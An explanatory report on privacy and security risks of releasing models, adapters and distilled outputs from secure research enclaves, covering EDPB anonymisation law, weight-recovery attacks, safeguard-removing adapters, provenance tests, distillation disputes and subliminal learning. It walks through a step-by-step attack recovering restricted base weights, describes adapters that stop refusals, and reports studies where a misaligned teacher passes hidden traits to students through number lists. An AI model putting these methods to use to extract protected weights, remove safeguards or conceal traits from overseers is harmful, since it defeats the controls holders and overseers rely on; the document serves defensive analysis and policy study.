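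Brännvall and colleagues leave open whether documents alone could ever show that a model is safe to release. In their example, a hospital wants to release a logistic regression with a few coefficients, trained on several thousand patients and equally accurate on training cases and new ones. Training dozens of shadow models to attack it seems like a waste of effort, since checkers already release similar regressions after looking at the number of observations. For a neural network with millions of weights, the documents can help a checker decide how much testing to do, but they are too weak to replace testing.

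### Why released weights need stronger evidence

A hospital that wants to share a model can release the weights or keep them on its own server and answer queries. Mostly the same membership tests apply in both cases, but the attacker's opportunities are very different.

Someone who has the weights can query the model without limits or monitoring, and can also examine the weights directly. In some cases, researchers have reconstructed a significant part of a classifier's training data from its weights. The operator of a query service can limit who asks, how often, and how much detail each answer contains. These limits are imperfect because an attacker can open many accounts, and attacks can work even when the service returns only a label such as "high risk".

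The operator can also respond when someone publishes a better attack, by tightening the limits, retraining the model or shutting the service down. Attackers keep the answers they already have but get no new ones. Nobody can do this once weights are released, because copies may be anywhere. Kerasidou, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data*, add that a released model may be reused many times, and that combining it with new data could make people identifiable years later, when it may be unclear who is legally responsible.

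Deleting a person's data afterwards does not solve the problem either. If a patient withdraws consent after the release, the hospital can retrain its own copy without that patient's record, but not the copies that others hold. Retraining can also expose other people. Brännvall and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed the 10% of records most exposed to a membership attack and trained new models on the rest. Some records that had been safe became exposed, probably because they were the most unusual of those left.

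Testing a model with a worst-case attack like the one in SACRO-ML gives a margin of safety against better-informed attackers, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable to a better attack method. Only a proved limit on leakage holds against every method, so the case for differential privacy, which provides such a limit, is strongest when an enclave releases weights. If the smallest practical ε is too large to give much protection, a query service is probably the better choice for sensitive data.

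### The European legal standard

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, does not apply to anonymous data, so a recipient can use an anonymous model freely. A recipient of a model that is not anonymous may be handling patients' personal data, with all the legal duties that involves.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, addressed this question in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (EDPB, 2024), the board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities should judge each case. Two things must be very unlikely for every person in the training data:

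- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain it by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident

The EDPB requires the likelihood to be "insignificant". Authorities have to consider every means that the organisation or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including direct access to the model. They may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use. Differential privacy and measures against overfitting count in a model's favour, but no single measure is conclusive. The EDPB says that passing tests against known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". The organisation should also document who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the protection works, it can conclude that the organisation has failed in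 its duty to demonstrate compliance.

In July 2026 the board published broader draft guidance covering all kinds of data, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (EDPB, 2026). The consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), and the text may still change. Under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another that knows more.

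The draft's most relevant test for models compares what can be inferred with and without one person's data. Suppose someone uses a model to infer that John Smith has diabetes. The organisation trains, or imagines training, a second model on the same data without his records. If the inference works only with the first model, it depends on his data and counts against anonymity. If it works equally well with both, it comes from general patterns, and the draft allows it.

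Differential privacy limits how much the results can differ between two datasets, D and D′, one with a given patient's record and one without it. A membership test measures whether an attacker can notice that difference. Training a separate model without each of 20,000 patients would be impractical, so a checker can approximate the comparison by testing training records against records held out of training. The checker has to do this before the enclave deletes the original data.

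Under the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it, so identifying one person can be enough to fail. However, a method that happens to get one employee's salary right does not count if the attacker cannot tell which employee it was. The EDPB does not treat a ban in a contract as equivalent to a ban in law, so GRAIMATTER's recommendation to forbid data extraction in a model's licence would do little by itself to make the model anonymous.

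Brännvall and colleagues, who responded to the consultation, list what the draft leaves open. It does not explain:

- how to design or validate a test
- what a test averaged over thousands of people shows about any one of them
- whether the thing to assess is a model's weights or its answers
- how to allow for future attacks on a release that nobody can withdraw
- whether differential privacy is enough, and with what ε (the draft never mentions it)
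- when documents are enough without an attack

The draft does not mention secure data enclaves either, so it is unclear how an airlock should assess a model when its recipients know more than the researchers inside the enclave.

### Whether weights are personal data at all

Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) that large language models store no personal data.

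One reason is that these models represent text as fragments. A model splits the name Mia Müller into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learns how likely each fragment is to follow others. European courts have treated items such as IP addresses and vehicle numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or to something that person owns. The authority argued that neither the fragments nor the learned relationships between them point to a person in this way.

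The other reason is that the law disregards means of identification that are illegal or take disproportionate effort. The authority argued that extraction attacks need expertise and time, may break German law, and require access to the training data to confirm that the output is real.

On this view, people could not demand that a developer delete their data from a model, but they could still make demands about what a chatbot writes. A company could also lawfully use a model that someone else had trained unlawfully.

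The argument from fragments is not very convincing, because a text file also stores a name as separate characters. What matters is whether someone can recover the name and phone number. The EDPB took this position five months later, writing that information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), also stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

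The argument from effort is better, but it depends on the model and on who can use it. Noor and colleagues extracted phone numbers from fine-tuned models with ordinary prompts, though they had to know the exact text that came before each number. Someone with the weights can keep trying for years. Hamburg's point about confirming the output is also reasonable, and it resembles the EDPB's example of a salary that an attacker cannot match to an employee. *Language models with and without personal data*, a commentary by the law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position. It treats the prompt as the means of identification, so whether a model contains personal data depends on how likely people are to enter the right prompt in a given application.

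Brännvall and colleagues distinguish what a model's weights store from whether its behaviour depends on someone's data. Inspecting a large model can't reveal what its weights store. An enclave can test for that dependence before release, while it still has the training data.

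## Fine-tuned weights and adapters made from restricted weights

When a hospital releases a model, its main concern is the patients in the training data. With restricted weights, the base model is confidential too, and a checker first has to know what its holder wants to protect. There are four main possibilities:

- The weights themselves. The holder may not want anyone outside the approved group to have a working copy, because the model may be worth a lot of money.
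- The capability the weights give. The holder may care less about the exact numbers than about what they let someone do, such as design a protein or find flaws in software.
- Versions without safeguards. Developers usually train a model to refuse some requests, and further training can undo this. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that somebody has removed the safeguards.
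- Traces of private training data. The holder may have trained the base model on medical records or licensed text, and the researcher may have added private data of their own.

A file can be safe in one of these respects but not another. A small file might be useless as a copy of the base model but still reveal information about a patient, or remove the safeguards from a model the recipient already has.

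### A fully fine-tuned model

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but it changes most of them very little. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, compared the overall size of the change with that of the base weights in fine-tuned models, including an image model for recognising cars, and found that the change was typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. At that scale, a weight of 0.5 might change by 0.0005 to 0.005.

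Counting how many weights changed can be misleading. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published language models before and after different stages of training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged to within 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. A checker who saw only the second figure might think the researcher had made a mostly new model, when it is the old one with most of its weights slightly adjusted.

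For most practical purposes, releasing a fully fine-tuned model also releases the base model. The recipient gets a model with most of the base model's abilities, can train it further, and can try to remove its safeguards. The fine-tuned model probably also retains much of the text that the base model had memorised.

Disguising fine-tuned weights doesn't make them safe to release. Some developers secretly reorder or transform a fine-tuned model's weights so that it gives the same answers but others can't usefully combine it with other models. Guo and colleagues undid this by finding the transformation that brought the disguised weights closest to the public base model. In one test, a defence had cut a combined model's average accuracy on eight image tasks from 67% to 5%, and their attack restored it to 66%. An outsider who has never seen a restricted base model can't make this comparison,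 but can still use the disguised model without undoing the disguise.

The main exception is a fine-tuned model from which the researcher has deliberately removed something, such as knowledge about dangerous pathogens. The holder might let that version leave the enclave but still want to keep the original there.

### How an adapter changes the model

The most common kind of adapter, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), follows the formula

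W' = W + BA

Here W is a grid of the base model's weights, W' is the same grid after fine-tuning, and B and A are the adapter's two thin grids. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a grid the same size as W, so the result can be added to W.

The number 16 is the adapter's rank. Any grid of numbers can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each made by multiplying one column by one row, and the rank is the fewest patterns that add up to the grid. A large grid of trained weights typically has a rank in the thousands, but the rank of BA is at most 16.

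| | Numbers to store |
|---|---|
| Base weights W | 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 |
| Adapter B and A | (4,096 × 16) + (16 × 4,096) = 131,072 |
| Adapter as a share of W | 0.78% |

A researcher can publish B and A alone, or can merge them into the original weights by calculating W + BA and publish the result. A merged model is a complete set of weights that anyone can run, so releasing it carries the same risks as releasing a fully fine-tuned model. An enclave that decides to release adapters has to specify unmerged ones.

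### What an adapter reveals without its base model

An ordinary adapter can't contain the base model, because 131,072 numbers can't hold 16.8 million independent ones. But it reveals the dimensions of the layers the researcher adapted, which a developer might want to keep secret.

The adapter also depends on the base model in a less obvious way. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, show that for one layer and a simple training method, the total change is

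W' − W = −Σ ηₜ gₜᵀxₜ

At training step t, xₜ is the list of numbers entering the layer, gₜ measures how the model's error would change with each of the layer's outputs, and ηₜ is the step size. The change is therefore built from values computed inside the base model as it processes the training examples. An adapter is a compact version of such a change, so it carries some trace of both the base model and the data, even though nobody can read W from it.

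Some adapters contain pieces of the base model. Training normally starts from an adapter that adds nothing, but *GRAFT* (Dinh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative called PiSSA, which builds the starting adapter from the strongest patterns in the base weights. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, could no longer produce coherent pictures after the four strongest patterns were removed from its weight grids. A rank-16 adapter could easily hold four patterns. A checker can find out from the training code how the adapter started, and can also compare the adapter directly with the base model's strongest patterns, since the enclave has the base model.

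An adapter can reveal a lot about its training data. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 adapters for a small language model, two on each of 18 public datasets. A simple classifier using 48 summary statistics of an adapter's weights always identified its training dataset, compared with 5.6% accuracy from guessing. The classifier was still always right after Rane added a third adapter for each dataset, trained on a new and usually quite different sample of it.

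However, the classifier had been trained on other adapters made from the same datasets. When it had to name only the subject of an unfamiliar dataset, such as medicine or computer code, it was right 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With so few datasets, that difference could be due to chance. Text written by the adapted models revealed the subject 64% of the time. An outsider without a restricted base model can't generate that text or train comparison adapters, so these results probably overstate what most readers of a published adapter could learn.

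People who have the base model can infer the training data much more easily, because they can compare the model before and after the researcher's training. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) collects fifteen membership inference attacks, some of which use the base model as a reference. If the adapted model assigns a clinical letter a much higher probability than the base model does, the letter may have been in the training data. An enclave should therefore run its privacy tests on an adapter with the base model attached.

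A published adapter can also undermine a model's safeguards. Suppose 40 institutions have approved access to a restricted model that refuses certain requests, and one of them publishes an adapter that stops the refusals. The adapter is useless to the public, who don't have the model, but everyone at the other 39 institutions can now run an unsafe version. It may be possible to automate a first check of adapter files. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) compares ways of scoring adapters for signs of harmful training, including some that use only the adapter's weights.

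### Recovering the base model from several releases

Differencing, in which someone combines harmless statistics to learn a hidden value, has a close counterpart here. Suppose a research group publishes an adapter with one paper and the merged model with another. Anyone can then calculate

W = W' − BA

If a weight is 0.5031 in the merged model and the adapter added 0.0031, the base weight is 0.5000. Repeating this subtraction for every weight recovers the base model, apart from rounding errors. This matters most when the holder would allow the merged model to be released but not the base model, for instance because the researcher had trained dangerous knowledge out of the merged model.

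An attacker with enough merged models doesn't need any of the adapters. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, were concerned about developers who train a model to be safe and publish only the safe version. Their method relies on the fact that the base model differs from every merged model by a low-rank change. Many different grids are that close to one merged model, but far fewer are that close to five of them at once. The attack finds the right grid by repeated guessing:

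1. The attacker averages the merged models' weights and uses the result as a first guess at W.
2. The attacker subtracts this guess from each merged model and keeps only the strongest patterns in what remains, up to the adapter's rank. This gives a guess at each model's adapter.
3. The attacker subtracts each guessed adapter from its merged model and averages the results, which gives a better guess at W.
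4. The attacker repeats the second and third steps until the guesses stop changing.

The attack needs no training data and doesn't involve running the model. Horwitz and colleagues tried it on five fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion from a public website. The typical squared error relative to the original model's weights was about 10⁻¹⁸ for a recovered weight, compared with 10⁻⁷ for a fine-tuned one. On a measure of visual difference where 0 means identical, pictures from the recovered model scored 0.009 against the original's, while those from the fine-tuned versions averaged 0.51.

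The attack on Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, used 12 merged models from one stage of training and 8 from another. The calculation can take less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. The attacker doesn't need to know the adapters' ranks in advance, because subtracting one merged model from another cancels the base model and leaves a matrix whose rank reveals them.

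Enclaves could check for this more easily than for differencing between tables. An enclave could run Horwitz and colleagues' attack on the new merged model together with all those already released. Because it has the base model, it could measure exactly how close the attack gets to recovering the base weights. Every institution with access to the base model would have to share one register of releases, since an attacker can combine files from all of them. The check would cover only known attacks, and Horwitz and colleagues expect future attacks to need fewer models. Releasing only unmerged adapters is simpler, because none of the files contains W.

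Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence against this attack in 2024, but Ahn and colleagues have since proposed one for models that run on phones. Their method moves the strongest patterns out of the base model and into the adapters, and locks part of each adapter behind a key in the phone's secure hardware. With this defence in place, the attack failed to recover the original weights, regardless of how many adapters it used.

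Ahn and colleagues also tried to repair the damaged base model by retraining it on 100,000 examples. Its score for matching pictures to descriptions rose from 0.118 to 0.231, compared with 0.267 for the original. They describe this as far below the original, but retraining recovered about three quarters of the loss in score. They aim for practical resistance to attack and do not offer a cryptographic guarantee. The defence would also be awkward for scientific publishing, since every reader would need the key and suitable hardware.

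Horwitz and colleagues did not extend their attack to fully fine-tuned models, where the change usually isn't low-rank. Findings by Mukherjee and colleagues suggest another attack, which they did not test, on models trained with reinforcement learning. If most weights stay the same in each model, an attacker could compare several models and take the most common value for each weight. This would probably fail to recover some weights, because different training runs tend to change the same ones. In one comparison of two runs, about 60% of the weights that one run changed had also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

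### Publishing only the difference

Developers were already publishing weight changes without the base model in 2023. The research group LMSYS made the chatbot Vicuna by fine-tuning LLaMA, a language model that Meta provided to researchers under a restrictive licence. The *Vicuna Model Card* says the training data were conversations that users had shared on the website ShareGPT. LMSYS could not pass on Meta's weights, so it subtracted them from Vicuna's and published the difference, W' − W, as a "delta". The documentation for FastChat, the group's software, says it did this "to comply with the LLaMA model license".

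A user who had LLaMA ran a short program that produced Vicuna by adding LLaMA's weights to a file of the differences between the two models. The difference file was useless to anyone without LLaMA. Unlike an adapter, it was as large as the model, and rebuilding the version of Vicuna with 13 billion weights took about 60 GB of memory.

This arrangement is attractive for restricted weights because a researcher can publish the file openly and other approved users can check the work, while the holder still decides who can run the model. But it depends on the base model staying secret, and LLaMA leaked. The European Open Source AI Index lists another difference file for LLaMA, from a chatbot called StableVicuna, and notes that leaked copies of the base model circulated widely. Anyone with a leaked copy could rebuild both chatbots.

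A leak of this kind makes every difference file and adapter published for the base model usable. Researchers may have released dozens of them over several years, assuming outsiders couldn't use them. An enclave could allow for this by testing the rebuilt model and considering whether its release would be acceptable if the base model leaked. The leaked base model would probably be a bigger problem than an adapter that improves predictions about enzymes, but an adapter that removes safeguards could make the leak considerably worse.

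Vicuna's training recipe also worked on another model. In August 2023 LMSYS released version 1.5, based on Llama 2, a newer model that Meta had made much more widely available. The old difference files did not work with Llama 2, but LMSYS could repeat the training. FastChat lists 370 million tokens of fine-tuning data for both this version and the previous one.

If a training recipe works equally well on a public model, keeping the adapter inside the enclave protects very little, because anyone can read the paper, collect similar data and train their own. For a harmless project, this is a reason to release the adapter, since the restricted base model contributed little that others can't get elsewhere. For a dangerous one, the checker should worry about the training data, code and written instructions at least as much as the adapter. Enclave staff could test this by running the recipe on the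 best public model and comparing the results.

### Whether an adapter works on a different base model

An adapter would be less safe to release if outsiders could attach it to a public model and get the same benefit. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) states that this doesn't work directly without retraining. Even two models with the same architecture usually represent information differently, so a change designed for one is unlikely to work in the other.

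Son and colleagues measured the effect with two image models that had the same architecture but different training data. They fine-tuned the first model on eight tasks and transferred the changes to the second. These were full weight changes, not adapters, but the obstacle is the same:

| Version of the second model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62.2% |
| With the first model's changes added directly | 54.2% |
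| With the changes translated by their method | 80.0% |
| Fine-tuned directly | 92.9% |

Adding the changes directly made the model worse. Translating them first, using five examples of each category, recovered about 18 of the 31 points that fine-tuning would have gained. The evidence for language models is more limited. The experiment transferred changes from a larger version of the T5 model to a smaller one and tested only how useful the smaller model's internal representations became. That measure improved by 12 points with 50 examples.

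To translate the changes, Son and colleagues had to run both base models on the same examples and compare their internal activity. Dinh and colleagues did something similar to move adapters from a Qwen language model to a related model that also handles images, then trained the adapters further on the new tasks. This worked better than starting from scratch on most of those tasks. *Cross-LoRA* reports transfer between the Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma families without examples or extra training, but its method aligns the weights of the two base models. Somebody who has never had the restricted base model can't use any of these methods.

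The translation that Dinh and colleagues use depends only on the two base models and the examples, so one translation works for every adapter. If an approved researcher published a translation from a restricted model to a public one, outsiders could use it to convert every adapter already released for the restricted model. Output checkers should therefore treat such a file as sensitive, even though it contains no adapter and no base weights.

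Closely related models are the other weak point. *LoRA-X* (2025) describes adapters that people can move between versions of an image model without retraining, because their corresponding layers are similar. If a holder made a restricted model by training a public one further on confidential data, an adapter for the restricted model might also work fairly well on the public one. Before releasing an adapter, an enclave can attach it to the most closely related public models and measure how much it improves their performance.

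### Tracing a released model to its base

If somebody publishes a fine-tuned version of a restricted model without permission, the holder can usually establish where it came from. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) describe a test for this in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. A model's hidden units, the small components that make up each layer, start with random weights and keep their positions during training. The 12th unit in a layer of a fine-tuned model therefore still resembles the 12th unit in the same layer of its base model, while models trained separately show no such relationship. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, and calculates the probability that the positions would agree this well by chance.

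Zhu and colleagues applied this to 210 pairs of models, 69 of them related, and correctly identified every related pair. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as its base model, Llama 2, was trained on. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from Llama 2.

Someone can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units, which doesn't affect the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that first matches the units by how they respond to text. It still worked after they retrained whole layers from scratch, and it could show which layers of a large model developers had used to build a smaller one. A thief might also blend a restricted model with several public ones. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for finding all of a model's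 ancestors at a chosen confidence level, and tests it on 455 models.

When a model is available only through a query service, the holder of the restricted weights has to compare its answers with those of the base model to test whether it was derived from them. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tested this approach on over 600 models. It found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were derived, so a match can justify an investigation but not settle it. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) uses prompts designed to bring out preferences peculiar to one base model, and reports almost no false positives among about 700 models.

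These tests identify a leaked model's base model but not who leaked it. If 40 institutions had access, the holder also needs records of who made which version. An enclave that keeps a copy of every released file, as ERICA does, could compare the leaked model with its own archive. Unmerged adapters are harder to trace because they contain no base weights to compare, though the holder can attach one to the base model and see whether it works.

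Provenance tests may be more useful before release than afterwards, since finding a leaked copy does not recall it. A researcher might describe a file as a small model trained from scratch when it is a cut-down version of the restricted one. The enclave has both sets of weights, so it can run the stronger kind of test before releasing the file. The test won't detect a model trained from a new random start to imitate the restricted model's answers. Zhu and colleagues count such a model as independent, even if it has learned much of what the original can do.

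## Distilled models and generated data made from restricted weights

A researcher can distill a restricted model, called the teacher, into a second model, called the student. Sharing the student can pass on much of what the teacher does without releasing any of the teacher's weights.

The simplest version uses only the teacher's text. *HEAL* (2026), which is about distilling reasoning, describes a typical procedure:

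1. The researcher collects a set of questions, such as maths problems.
2. The teacher writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question.
3. A check removes bad solutions, for instance those with the wrong final answer.
4. The researcher trains the student to reproduce the remaining solutions word by word.

For each solution, the training reduces

L = −Σ log pₛ(wₜ | question, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is the teacher's t-th token and pₛ is the probability that the student gave it. A token to which the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the total, and one to which it gave 90% adds only 0.1. The student therefore changes most where it would have written something different.

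A more informative version uses the teacher's full probabilities. Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the text shows only the one it picked. Suppose the teacher is completing "take the tablets with" and gives "food" 60%, "water" 30% and "milk" 10%. A text file might record only "food". A file of probabilities also shows that "water" was a reasonable choice and "milk" a less likely one. The student can then learn from

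D = Σ p_T(v) log (p_T(v) / pₛ(v))

where p_T(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. D is zero only if the two models agree exactly. If the student gave the three words 40%, 40% and 20%, D would be about 0.09.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes a variant in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities at every position, so the teacher corrects the mistakes the student actually makes. A student can even learn without seeing any examples from the teacher. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher only gives each of the student's answers a numerical score.

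Customers of a commercial chatbot usually see only text. A researcher who has the weights can also calculate the probability of every possible next token, and so can distil the model more efficiently than a customer can. Output checkers should therefore be more cautious about releasing text with these probabilities than the same text alone.

Distillation does not copy the teacher's weights, and the student can give the same answers as the teacher even if its size and design are different. Provenance tests therefore classify the student as an independent model. The enclave can instead detect distillation by logging use of the teacher, since the researcher has to run it many times on the enclave's computers.

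A distilled model mostly learns the knowledge and skills that the questions elicit from the original model. Ten thousand maths solutions will teach it little about designing proteins, so a checker who wants to know what it might have learned should ask for the questions as well as the distilled model.

### How much a student learns

Distillation can work with little data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. These models had probably learned most of the underlying knowledge before fine-tuning, and the examples trained them to use it.

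A small student can also get close to a much larger model on a narrow task. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) compares models on AIME 2024, a difficult American maths competition. A model with 8 billion weights, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored 86%, while a model with 235 billion weights scored 85.7%. The paper reports that the larger model took nearly 60,000 times as much computation to train. That figure presumably counts only the small model's distillation and leaves out its earlier ordinary training, but someone who starts from a free public model only has to do the distillation.

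The student's size matters too. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), researchers distilled a teacher into students of several sizes and scored each student on its most common answer to each maths problem over many attempts. The 4-billion-weight student's score rose from 0.656 to 0.792, while the score of the smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, went from 0.400 to 0.398.

All these results come from maths, where a program can easily check the answers and discard bad examples. They are weaker evidence about subjects such as laboratory biology, where checking an answer may take an experiment.

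The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that distillation can't directly advance the state of the art, because it needs an existing teacher. This limit does little to protect the holder of restricted weights. If the restricted model is better than any public model, a slightly worse student could still be the best model available to the public.

### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

The largest published account of distillation without permission comes from Anthropic, which says it was the target. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published that February, accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in breach of its terms of service.

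| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, control of a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

Some of the requests match the methods above. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which produces worked solutions for a student model to copy. In other requests, Claude marked answers against a list of criteria, so that its scores could guide another model's training. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

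Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other firms. Its post describes this evidence without reproducing the records, and doesn't measure how much the exchanges improved anyone's model. Anthropic competes with the three companies and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so it has an interest in the conclusion. None of the three responded to requests for comment, according to a news report on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*, places the accusation in a long-running debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method" when a company applies it to its own models.

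Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy chief, made a similar accusation in July, alleging that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). This time a Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, responded, pointing out that Fable had come out on 1 July and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 15 July. Xia joked that training a new leading model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record, according to the Chinese financial news report *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* (华尔街见闻). This is a reasonable objection to the claim about Fable, but it doesn't address earlier Claude models.

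China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked any actual evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, available in English from CSET). Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers outside the company also pointed to a lack of evidence. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

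Even if the details remain in dispute, the account gives a rough idea of how much text a serious developer might want. The number of examples is also an incomplete guide to their value, since DeepSeek's alleged total was about 1% of MiniMax's but still 150 times the 1,000 examples that have been enough for some student models.

### What a reader of generated data can miss

Instead of a distilled model, a researcher may ask to take out generated data, such as answers, test questions or protein sequences. A reviewer can read only a sample of a large file, so this data is harder to check than its readability suggests. If the reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen items and finds nothing wrong, up to about 1% of the file could still be bad (at 95% confidence), which is 100,000 items in a file of 10 million.

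Reading more items also doesn't reveal how useful the whole file is as training material. Each correct solution to an algebra problem is harmless on its own. Anthropic makes the same point about requests, noting that a prompt asking Claude to act as a data analyst looks ordinary until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. As with differencing, the risk comes from the combination, so a checker who approves items one at a time will miss it.

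A file can also pass a trait to a model trained on it, even if the trait appears nowhere in the file's contents. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this in 2025 as subliminal learning. *Nature* published their work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

They first gave a teacher model a trait, either by fine-tuning it or by adding an instruction such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." They then asked the teacher to do something unrelated, typically to continue a list of random three-digit numbers, and filtered out every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. They fine-tuned a student on the remaining lists, without the owl instruction, and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was. For comparison, they trained a second student on numbers from a teacher with no added trait.

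The student often acquired the teacher's preference from the numbers alone. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning. A teacher that Cloud and his co-authors had made misaligned, meaning inclined to harmful behaviour, could pass that on too. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller public model, it appeared for only four animals: cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

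Cloud and his co-authors found that the effect depended on the teacher and student having the same base model, and their mathematical analysis suggests why. A teacher with a preference for owls is the base model plus a small change to its weights, and that change slightly affects everything the teacher writes, including its numbers. When a student with the same base learns to imitate those numbers, its weights move in partly the same direction, so it also acquires the preference for owls. A student that started from different weights can learn to imitate the same numbers through a different change to its weights.

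### Replications and limits

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. Each teacher produced 30,000 lists of numbers, of which 10,000 went into training. They confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and extended it to actors and politicians. In the most striking case, a student trained on ordinary numbers named Donald Trump in 0.06% of its answers, while one trained on a Trump-loving teacher's numbers did so in 78%. Lists of chess moves also carried preferences, though less strongly.

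They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A person reading the lists would presumably do no better.

Ministral 8B showed almost none of the effect. Qwen students trained on numbers from teacher models that favored dogs, elephants or tigers became less likely to name those animals.

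Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. In their experiments, neither very low nor very high ranks for the student's adapter worked well. At rank 32, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers, up from 9% before training. When they removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training, the figure fell to 13%. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

Tang and colleagues disagree on the last point, having produced the effect with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a small public model. They also found that the teacher and student don't have to share a base model. They trained many students on number lists, under many different settings, and counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did:

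| Teacher and student | Share of students above every comparison student | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model, with different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

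The effect therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is much stronger with one when the student sees only text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. This may be partly because a small effect that appears in a minority of runs is easy to miss. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models also came after unusually long training, which had damaged the student's general language ability.

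Sharing a base mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities. The preference then passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, even though the text never mentioned the animal. Much of this signal was explicit, however, because the teacher's probabilities included those for the animal's name. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the calculation, almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one, though some of the effect remained between identical models.

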